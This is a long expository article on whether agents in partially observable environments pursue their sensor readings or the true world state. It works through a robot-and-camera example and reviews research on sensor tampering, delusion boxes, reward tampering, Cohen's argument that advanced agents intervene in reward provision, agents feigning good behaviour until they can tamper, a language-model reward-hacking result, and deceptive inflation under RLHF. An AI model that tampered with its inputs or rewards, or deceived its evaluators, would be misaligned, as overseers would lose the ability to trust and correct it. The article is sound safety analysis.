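# Observation-based and world-state reward hypotheses for agents in partially observable environments

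## Partial observability, beliefs and rewards

An agent in a partially observable environment has to act on facts it cannot observe directly. For example, a robot that looks after a house plant needs to keep the soil wet, but it sees only a camera image, which is sometimes wrong. If the robot learned to do this well by trial and error, it may have learned to pursue wet soil or, equally, images in which the plant looks healthy. When the camera works and the robot can change the image only by watering the plant, both goals lead to much the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from watching the robot which one it has.

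Researchers usually write an agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The function's input could be the state of the world, the agent's sensor readings, or the agent's own beliefs. The choice matters most when the agent can improve its readings without improving anything else.

### The standard model

The usual model of acting under such conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it has these parts:

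- a set of states S. The hidden state s is the facts about the environment at a given moment;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations. An observation o is what the agent's sensors deliver at one step;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has just led to state s′;
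- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as one now.

The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of its rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state s in an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) but only the observation o in a POMDP, where a good choice may therefore depend on its whole history of actions and observations.

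The model has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and her co-authors stress that every action, in general, both changes the world and yields information, and that a good plan weighs the two effects together. For example, a robot that moves and hits a wall also learns where the wall is.

### The plant and the camera

The plant robot is a simple example of this model. The soil is either wet or dry, and the robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each. It receives one camera image, which matches the soil (green for wet, brown for dry) with probability 0.9. The robot then takes one action and receives a second image.

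| Action | Cost | Soil afterwards | Chance that the second image is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | as before | 0.9 if wet, 0.1 if dry |
| Water the plant | 0.2 | wet | 0.9 |
| Put a green filter on the lens | 0.1 | as before | 1 |

Before it acts, the robot can also read a soil probe, which detects without error whether the soil is wet or dry. Reading the probe subtracts c from the robot's reward. The robot then chooses only one action, so the discount factor has no effect.

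The filter differs from the other items in the list because it works through the observation function alone. Watering, for example, works through the transition function by changing the soil, which then changes the image. Using the filter is a minor case of sensor tampering, which means acting on a sensor or its input so that the observations improve while the state they normally indicate does not.

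### From observations to beliefs

A robot that remembered its entire history would soon have too much to remember, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. POMDP methods therefore replace the history with a belief, a probability distribution over hidden states given that history. A correctly computed belief keeps all the information the history contains about the current state.

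After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over s is the predicted probability of ending up in s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) multiplies this by the probability of observing o if action a led to s′. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

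Suppose the first image is brown. No action came before it, so the prediction is the starting probability of 0.5 for wet soil and 0.5 for dry. A brown image has probability 0.1 if the soil is wet and 0.9 if it is dry. Multiplying these by the prediction gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for wet and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for dry. The products sum to 0.5, so the belief that the soil is wet is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The robot's next belief depends on its action. If it does nothing and the second image is green, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for wet and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for dry, so the robot is back at even odds. If it waters, the prediction already puts all the probability on wet soil, and no image can shift it. If it fits the filter and has a correct model of it, the robot expects a green image whether the soil is wet or dry. Seeing green therefore leaves its belief in wet soil at 0.1, and it still thinks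 the soil is probably dry.

Over several steps, even failing to see something becomes evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells, where the third from the left is a recognizable goal and the other three look the same. A robot starts in one of the three look-alike cells, each equally likely, and tries to move east. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west. After one move without observing the goal, the robot's belief over the three look-alike cells, from left to right, is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has become fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though it observed the same thing each time.

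The usual belief update uses actions and observations but ignores rewards. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* questions this convention. If the plant robot received a reward whenever the soil was wet, and could observe that reward, it would serve as a second soil probe. The plant example keeps to the convention, so the reward on the soil measures what the robot is trying to achieve, but the robot gets no signal telling it whether it has succeeded.

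### Three hypotheses about the goal

A world-state reward, R(s), is a function of the hidden state and perhaps the action. For the plant robot, it is 1 if the soil is wet after the action. An observation reward, r(o), is a function of the agent's current observation. For the same robot, it is 1 if the second image is green. The penalties in the table are subtracted from both rewards, as is the penalty for reading the probe if the robot reads it.

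Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward function as a way of writing down a goal, with preferences as its meaning. They recall the classical result that rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it does not change the preferences. A reward of 1 for wet soil therefore has meaning only in relation to other values, such as the penalty for watering, which is a fifth as large.

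Abel and Ho also remark that an agent in a partially observable environment only ever receives a stream of observations, so whatever it wants must show up in how it steers that stream. This seems to threaten the distinction between observation and world-state rewards, since it makes every goal, in one sense, a goal about observations. An agent with a world-state reward chooses by its expected reward given its history, which is a function of past actions and observations. But that expectation depends on the whole history, interpreted through a model of how the world produces it, while the observation reward depends only on the latest image. After the filter goes on, the latest image is green, but the history still indicates that the soil is dry. The contrast would fade if the observation reward could depend on an unlimited window of past actions and images, which is why the definition restricts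 it to the current observation.

There is a complication from the other side too. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes in passing that one can trivially recast an observation-dependent reward as a state-dependent one. The recipe is to average r(o) over the observations that each state and action would produce:

r̄(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) r(o)

For the plant robot, the reward for a green image can be written as a table over soil and action, in which fitting the filter earns 1 whether the soil is wet or dry. An observation reward can always be written as a reward on states and actions in this way, as long as the sensors stay the same. If a camera that is right only 60 per cent of the time replaces the old one, every entry that depended on the old camera has to change, but the reward for wet soil itself stays the same.

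The third hypothesis is a belief-dependent reward, ρ(b), a function of the agent's belief. It is easy to confuse with the expected reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), that an agent with a world-state reward computes for each action under its current belief when planning in a POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that such an agent appears to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities, and therefore the expected reward, are the true ones. That reply depends on the model being correct. An agent that valued its confidence that the soil is wet would have a reason to corrupt the process that forms its beliefs, if it could, whereas an agent that valued wet soil would lack that reason.

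Other belief-dependent rewards do not match any world-state reward, even when the model is perfect. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced the general form in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* because a reward on states cannot express some objectives, such as reducing uncertainty about the state. Molloy (2026) states in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* that the problem is an ordinary POMDP exactly when the reward is linear in the belief, as in the sum above.

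One of Molloy's example rewards adds up, over all states, how far the belief is from the uniform distribution. For the plant robot, a belief of 0.1 in wet soil scores |0.1 − 0.5| + |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.8. A belief of 0.9 also scores 0.8, and a belief of 0.5 scores 0, so the robot is rewarded for being certain, whether it believes the soil is wet or dry. No reward that depends only on the soil can reproduce this, because its expected value is linear in the probability of wet soil. If it is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, it must also be the same at 0.5. With the sign reversed, the function rewards uncertainty, which Molloy connects with covert and privacy-preserving control.

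### The training reward and the learned goal

"Reward" also has an older, more literal meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is the signal that a training process gives an agent to make actions with good results more frequent. This signal can differ from what the designer wants, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish intended rewards, which encourage the task the designer has in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives.

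*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates that gap with an example similar to the plant robot. In a simulated garden, an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The training reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, tracks how many actually are. The garden also contains a bucket that, when over the agent's head, makes every tomato look watered, so the agent can stand there and earn the maximum reward without watering any. This is an instance of what the literature calls the delusion box problem.

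The garden example contrasts the training reward with the designer's intention. The goal that a trained agent ends up with is distinct from both. Everitt and colleagues mostly leave it aside, since they define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises its reward signal. They point to work by Hubinger and co-authors (2019) on the case where the learned model is itself an optimiser, in which getting the training process right and getting the learned model right are separate problems. Training selects for behaviour that scored well in the situations the agent encountered. A robot rewarded for green images may therefore have learned the goal of wet soil, if watering was the only way it found to get a green image. Similarly, a robot trained on a direct measurement of the soil could learn the goal of green images.

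R(s), r(o) and ρ(b) are hypotheses about the learned goal. Saying that the robot has an observation reward is a claim about what it now pursues, which can be true or false regardless of the signal used to train the robot.

### Reading the goal off the behaviour

Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and Choi and Kim (2011) reproduce his wording of the problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. The task is to "determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing" from measurements of the agent's behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances", "measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent", and a model of the physical environment, which includes the agent's own body.

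Much of the early work could do without the second item. As Choi and Kim observe, most IRL algorithms before theirs assumed an MDP, in which the agent sees the true state. If the observation is the state, then r(o) and R(s) are the same function, and the question of which one the agent has does not arise. It arises only when the image of the soil can differ from the soil itself, and the observer then needs to know what the agent's sensors received. A robot that leaves dry soil unwatered may have no interest in the soil, or it may have received one of the one in ten images that come out green by mistake.

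Even with all three kinds of data, the problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good, and infinitely many other reward functions usually fit too. The plant robot's observer has an easier problem, with two candidate rewards, the exact probabilities and costs, and a record of every image and probe reading the robot received. What would the robot have to do for the observer to know whether it values wet soil or green images?

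## Planning for what the sensors show and planning for what is there

The robot would have to take an action that is worth taking under one reward but not the other. Given the example's numbers, a planner can identify these actions. It assigns wet soil a probability of 0.1 after a brown first image and 0.9 after a green one. Each action then has the following expected reward, net of its cost.

| Action | Wet-soil reward, after brown | Wet-soil reward, after green | Green-image reward, after brown | Green-image reward, after green |
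|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Water the plant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fit the filter | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.18, for example, is the chance that the second image is green if the robot does nothing after a brown one. It is the sum of 0.1 × 0.9 for wet soil and 0.1 × 0.9 for dry soil that the camera gets wrong. The robot with the world-state reward waters after brown and does nothing after green. The robot with the observation reward fits the filter in both cases, but without a filter to fit, it would act just as the other robot does.

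The filter's small penalty is part of the reason. If the penalty were more than 0.3, the robot with the observation reward would water after a brown image instead. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general result for POMDPs without such penalties. They compare an action that sets the observation directly with actions that affect it only by changing the state. Suppose the direct action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while every other action has an expected reward no higher than some bound below 1. Then an agent with an observation reward does best to choose the direct action at every step, and its advantage is at least 1 minus the bound. For the plant robot the bound is 0.9, because the camera shows wet soil as brown one time in ten. If neither watering nor the filter carried a penalty, the filter's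 expected reward would still be 0.1 higher because the camera is imperfect.

### The delusion box

The plant robot has one filter with one effect, but the agents that Ring and Orseau studied in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) can change their own observations in any way. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. The box is a function d: O → O, so when the environment produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). Part of each action is a program for the box, which lets the agent choose d. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

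Ring and Orseau gave this box to four agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its history and needs unlimited computing power. The four differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1, the maximum, and can leave the rest of the observation alone.
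- The goal-seeking agent earns 1, once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. It programs the box to output the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition.
- The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box output a sequence that it cannot get wrong.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Observations that it wrote itself cannot tell it which world lies behind the box, so it does not use the box consistently.

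The goal-seeking agent can use the box without being confident that it exists. If three fake observations would meet the condition and the real task takes five steps, the agent uses the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 2³⁻⁵, or one quarter.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compactly. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be its expected average reward if it does not use the box. Using the box earns 1 if it exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so it is worth at least P. Not using it earns r if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not, so that is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box whenever

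P > rP + (1 − P), which rearranges to P(2 − r) > 1, or P > 1/(2 − r).

If the agent can earn 0.8 honestly, the threshold for P is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The threshold is 0.5 if the agent can earn nothing honestly, and it approaches 1 as the reward for honest work approaches 1.

The agent may well switch earlier, because the bounds assume that trying a box that does not exist earns nothing, and a failed attempt usually loses less reward than that. Suppose the plant robot has the observation reward and suspects that the filter is a dud that would not change the image. After a green first image, it installs the filter if the probability that the filter works is above about 0.56, because a dud would reduce its reward by only 0.1.

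Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because some are not full proofs. They assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly. That agent would also be of little use for looking after a plant because, as Hibbard points out, its goal is very specialised.

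The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which cuts them off from the world. This difference matters once the environment can overwrite the agent's program, which Ring and Orseau consider next. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. It can already have the maximum reward at every step, so only losing its code could reduce its total.

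*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to agents that have no opportunity to tamper yet but expect one. Such an agent would have a reason to preserve itself until then, and might do its assigned task in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. The argument is informal and concerns very capable agents with long horizons. If it is right, good behaviour before the opportunity arrives is weak evidence about the agent's goals.

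Much less capable planners sometimes get a similar result. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in a text version of the tomato garden, where GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward.

### One image, many states

A better observation reward would not solve the problem, even if it gave each image the grade that a wise person would give it after long reflection, because different states of the world can produce the same image. If the robot never touches the lens, a green first image means that the soil is wet with probability 0.9, but if the filter was on before the robot took the image, green gives no information about the soil and the probability stays at 0.5. No single grade for the image can be right in both cases.

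The behavior an observation reward encourages therefore depends on the environment as well as on the reward. A reward for green images encourages watering if that is the only way to turn a brown image green, but if a green filter is available, it also encourages fitting the filter over the lens. Locking the lens would not guarantee watering, because a robot with green paint could paint the dry soil and photograph it without tampering with the camera. To predict what r(o) will lead to, the designer has to know every way the agent could get the rewarded image.

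Grading the last n images instead of one does not help much unless n is very large. If the robot fitted the filter before the first of those images, all n are green. Richer observations do help, because fewer states then look alike. A wide-angle camera might show the edge of the filter. Full observability removes this obstacle. If the agent sees the state itself, and the environment is deterministic with finitely many states, there is always some reward on the current state that only a desirable policy maximises, though the designer still has to find it.

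A reward based on the whole history can also avoid the problem. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. It gives the agent reward only for as long as the agent has followed that policy. For the plant robot, the reward would be 1 for watering after a brown image or doing nothing after a green one, and 0 otherwise. It depends only on images and actions, and the robot never gains by using the filter. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who could write down this reward could have programmed the robot to follow the policy directly. They would prefer a reward that depends on whether the task is finished and leaves the agent to look for efficient ways of finishing it.

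### Scoring the inferred state

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the two kinds of planner side by side. Let B stand for the agent's own probabilities, s for the state that follows action a, and m for the reward that the agent's sensor reports. The value of an action is then

- for a reinforcement-learning agent, Σₛ Σₘ B(s | a) B(m | s) m;
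- for a utility agent, which scores states directly, Σₛ B(s | a) u(s).

The reported reward m does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A chess-playing reinforcement-learning agent would, if it could, make its sensor report a win, whereas a utility agent would try to win on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user the most pleasant delusions, which the reinforcement-learning agent would enter and the utility agent would not.

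A utility agent in a POMDP cannot see s, however, so it has to score something that it can compute. Hibbard's answer is a model-based utility function. The agent infers the most probable model q of its environment from its history h, and then scores the internal states z of that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

This is the expected world-state reward under the agent's belief, except that the agent has to learn the model as well as the state. The history includes the agent's actions, which Hibbard treats as essential because the plant robot could not account for the filter without them.

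Hibbard tests the idea on a small environment with three on/off variables that normally run through a cycle of seven configurations. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one variable takes the wrong value and breaks the sequence. The agent observes two variables and earns a reward of 1 when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a simple delusion box. If it overwrites them, it stops noticing the breaks, and its estimate of the hidden variable gets worse over time. The agent predicts this loss with its model, so it leaves its observations alone.

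In another example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe directly. The variable takes a new random value every four steps and stays constant in between. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations averages 0.5.

Tampering is unattractive in these examples because it does not improve the variable that the agent scores and because it destroys information that the agent needs later. The second reason does not always apply. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it. The plant robot does not need its second image either, because that image arrives after its only action. With the wet-soil reward, the robot avoids the filter only because fitting it carries a penalty of 0.1. Without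 the penalty, the robot would be indifferent after a green image between fitting the filter and doing nothing, so an observer who saw it fit the filter could not conclude that it valued green images.

Hibbard says that two examples are not a general proof. Everitt and colleagues analyse his proposal as a reward based on the agent's beliefs, an approach that needs further conditions to work.

### Whether the model contains the right concept

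The designer of a model-based utility function has to refer to things in a model that the agent has not learned yet. In Hibbard's approach, the designer writes a specification, such as a reward of 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the agent searches its learned model for a structure that fits. If the agent finds none, it fails or keeps searching. Everitt and Hutter add that designers may find it very hard to write a utility function over the agent's representation of the world if that representation is opaque to them, as in a neural network.

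The usual example is an agent that is supposed to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Its model might have no variable that corresponds to what people mean by diamond. A variable that only approximately matches could be just as bad. If it also covers some material that is easier to make, an agent that optimises hard enough will make that material instead.

The reply comes from representation learning, the study of how networks form internal features. Networks often learn human concepts that nobody specified. For example, OpenAI trained a network only to predict text and found that a single unit in it tracked sentiment. A designer might be able to find such a feature and define the utility function in terms of it. Small errors might also be tolerable, because an agent that counted only diamonds of the classic cut shape would still make many diamonds.

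But a feature that sorts ordinary cases correctly can fail when something searches for its extremes. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. More robust classifiers resist such changes better, which gives some reason for optimism, but a planner that can rearrange the world is much harder to withstand than small changes to a picture. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketches how training might lead an AI to care about diamonds while it is still weak and to keep caring as it becomes smarter. It presents this as a plausible story with real uncertainties, and one of the main ones is whether the right abstraction forms early enough.

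Letting the agent learn from its reward signal which states are good does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that treats the reported reward as evidence about the true utility function values every action exactly as the reinforcement-learning agent does. It can raise its estimate of the utility by faking the evidence. They fix this by allowing an action only if the rewards the agent expects to receive afterward match the rewards it would expect based on its beliefs about the utility function. This rules out actions that leave the sensor stuck at 1. The fix requires the agent's beliefs about rewards to agree with its beliefs about the utility function whenever nothing has tampered with the signal, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that robustly.

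The diamond problem also means that an observer who sees a robot refuse to tamper with its camera can conclude at most that the robot's goal is about something beyond the image. A robot that learned to value dark soil rather than wet soil has a world-state reward, so it would ignore the green filter, but it would be as willing to pour ink on the soil as water.

### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

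A camera and a reward function are separate parts of a system, and an agent might interfere with either. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to distinguish the two cases. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, circles are chance events and diamonds are rewards. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Such a path does not prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

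The path that the designer wants goes through the state:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

In reward function tampering, the agent changes the function that computes the reward. A node Θᴿ stands for that function's parameters, and the path is

A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

In input tampering, the function stays the same but receives misleading information. A node Θᴼ stands for the relationship between the observation and the features of the state that matter for the task, and the path is

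A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a gridworld in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles hold the reward function's weights for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can switch each weight between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both weights to +1 and then pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In another version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to its lens. It gets the maximum reward by filling all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

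The plant robot's filter and the delusion box are both examples of input tampering. If the robot edited the program that scores the images, that would be reward function tampering. Painting the soil green changes neither the camera nor the program, but it is still input tampering, because the definition concerns the relationship between the soil's wetness and the image. Keeping the soil so wet that the roots rotted would be neither kind of tampering. The robot's images would be accurate, and the fault would lie in rewarding wet soil whatever happens to the plant.

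Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. Designers can prevent reward function tampering by having the agent judge future outcomes with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function, since it doesn't use the new version to judge the outcome. Hibbard similarly proves that an agent will never change its utility function if it makes only changes that its current one rates as strict improvements, provided that the environment cannot read or alter its program. The result holds for both observation rewards and world-state rewards. A robot that plans for r(o) would therefore leave r(o) unchanged and still fit the filter.

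The agent's incentive to fake the image depends partly on whether it shares a sensor with the reward function. If both use the same camera, a fake image also deprives the agent of information it may need to earn later rewards. With separate sensors, that deterrent disappears. A robot that plans with a soil probe and gets its reward from a camera could cover the lens with the green filter and still detect that the soil is dry.

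## Why training data fit both goals

When the plant robot has no filter to put over its camera, the same policy is best under either reward. Training therefore favours that policy whether the designer scores the robot by the second image or by feeling the soil, and the trained robot might have either goal. It might also have neither, because a fixed rule to water whenever the image is brown would score just as well.

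The rewards under the two goals differ a little because the camera is wrong one time in ten. A robot scored by its soil therefore sometimes earns a reward along with a brown image. An agent could learn something from such cases, but only if it observes its rewards and tries to work out where they come from.

### A box, a camera and two models of reward

In the main example of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so if the agent behaves badly, a badly chosen reward cannot be the cause.

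In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, Cohen describes two models of the reward that fit the agent's experience equally well:

- in the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box;
- in the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. An agent that believes the distal model tries to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model tries to get a high number in front of the camera. A model could be even more proximal, with the reward being the number sent down the wire from the camera.

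Four premises lead to the conclusion that the agent will adopt the proximal model:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out convinced that the distal model is vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
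4. It can test the two models cheaply.

Cohen and Hutter describe such a test in their Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. The agent puts a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then equals the number on the paper, which shows that the distal model is false. From then on, the agent tries to maximise what the camera sees.

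The test can have only one result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera and therefore matches what the camera sees in every situation the agent could arrange. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that "no observation can refute" the idea that the reward signal is itself the goal. Ordinary data also fit the distal model, as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

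The plant robot could find evidence without an experiment if it observed its rewards. Suppose its reward comes from the second image. Watering always wets the soil, but one time in ten the second image is brown and the robot gets no reward. A robot that knew how watering works would notice that its reward depends on the image rather than the soil.

The test's value depends on the agent's horizon and on how plausible it finds the proximal model. Suppose the agent gives that model probability p, expects an average reward of r from honest work, and cares about the next n rewards. If the proximal model is right, learning this could raise each reward by up to 1 − r, so the test is worth at most about p · n · (1 − r). With p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and n = 1,000, that is 100. Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one model a billion times more likely than the other and cares about only five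 rewards. The test is then worth at most about five billionths, so the agent should not run it.

The premises can fail. Cohen expects the plausibility premise to fail for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model containing the Earth, a computer and people who could be influenced through pawn moves. The premise that the agent loses little by testing fails for an agent that optimizes only its next few rewards, since a test would use up much of that time. Cohen has also designed an agent that departs from usual planning by judging each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts, which makes it avoid actions it has never tried.

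To argue that such an agent would be catastrophic, Cohen also assumes that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward and that it would beat the people trying to stop it. The conclusion about which goal the agent adopts does not depend on these two assumptions.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that if a designer defines the reward on the hidden state and sends the agent no signal about it, the reward is unlearnable in general, even under assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. For example, two environments might produce the same observations whatever the agent does, while one rewards wet soil and the other rewards dry soil. The agent could never learn from experience which one it was in. It would need to know something about the reward in advance or receive a signal about it, which it could then mistake for the goal.

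### Reward that shapes a policy without becoming its goal

The main objection to this line of argument, made in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that reward changes an agent's policy during training, but the resulting policy need not represent reward, let alone pursue it.

The simplest policy-gradient method shows why. The policy π is a network with parameters θ. When the agent has taken action a after history h and received reward R, the algorithm changes the parameters by

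Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely after h. The reward only determines how large the change is, and the network never receives R as an input. If the plant robot waters after a brown image and gets a reward, it becomes more likely to water after brown images. If the robot never fits the filter during training, no update reinforces fitting it, however much reward that would have earned.

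The host of the Hear This Idea interview compares this to dog breeding. Someone who repeatedly breeds from the best of ten dogs will get dogs that do the task well, but no dog has to know about the selection or want to be selected.

The objection applies to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which use reward only to adjust the policy. It does not apply to an agent that learns a model of its reward and searches for the actions with the highest predicted total reward. AIXI and the other planners in the previous section maximise reward because they are programmed to, so the open question for a learning agent of this type is which model of reward it will learn. In systems that combine a trained policy with search, the objection applies only to the policy.

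Cohen replies that an advanced agent would still need something that functions as reward. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must learn what counts as success while playing, perhaps from the score on the screen. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

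For narrower agents, Cohen thinks the disagreement is partly over wording. Some people would say that a chess program just wants to win, whereas he would say that it believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it makes clear that the program needs a very strong bias towards the distal model.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Cohen's view, because natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a policy only by having someone live it out. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test policies on imagined cases, so it could prepare a policy for sperm banks before any existed. He expects better algorithms to remove policies that earn less reward much faster than evolution did, but this is a prediction about future systems, not an experimental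 result.

Cohen's argument also depends on the agent continuing to receive reward. Suppose an agent learns a game in which it must reach a star that is always on the right. If the star later appears on the left, Cohen thinks a capable agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible, moving right or reaching the star, and then correct itself. He acknowledges that this may be impossible in some actual experiments because the agent no longer sees its reward then. The plant robot also gets no reward signal while it works, so it cannot test where the reward came from and continues with whatever goal or habit it acquired in training.

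### What the agent sees and what the evaluator sees

In the magic box example, the camera is the agent's own sensor. In practice, the reward often depends on what the evaluator (the person whose judgments train the agent) sees. Suppose the plant's owner scores the robot from photographs that a second camera sends to a phone. The robot could then have learned to pursue wet soil, green images from its own camera, or green photographs on the phone.

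A goal about the photographs is a world-state reward rather than an observation reward as defined here, because the phone is not one of the robot's sensors. The goal concerns a part of the world that the owner did not have in mind. A robot with this goal would have a reason to replace the photographs, even while its own camera showed brown soil, but no reason to put a filter on its own lens.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where evaluators compare pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened. An algorithm infers a reward function from their choices and trains the agent to maximise it. The paper assumes that the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only part of it.

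Let G(τ) be the true return of trajectory τ, meaning its total reward, and let O(τ) be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator has a belief B about which trajectory produced these observations. The apparent return is the evaluator's estimate:

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ′ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′)

The evaluator is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its apparent return, G_obs, times a constant. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the observations are deterministic, so that each state always looks the same, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns G_obs, up to an added constant, instead of the true return G. It therefore favours the policy whose trajectories look best.

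The evaluator may overestimate a policy's return on some trajectories and underestimate it on others. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, each counting as zero on trajectories where the error goes the other way. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher average apparent return.
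- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower average true return.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator less likely to underrate the agent. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire hour with an advisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

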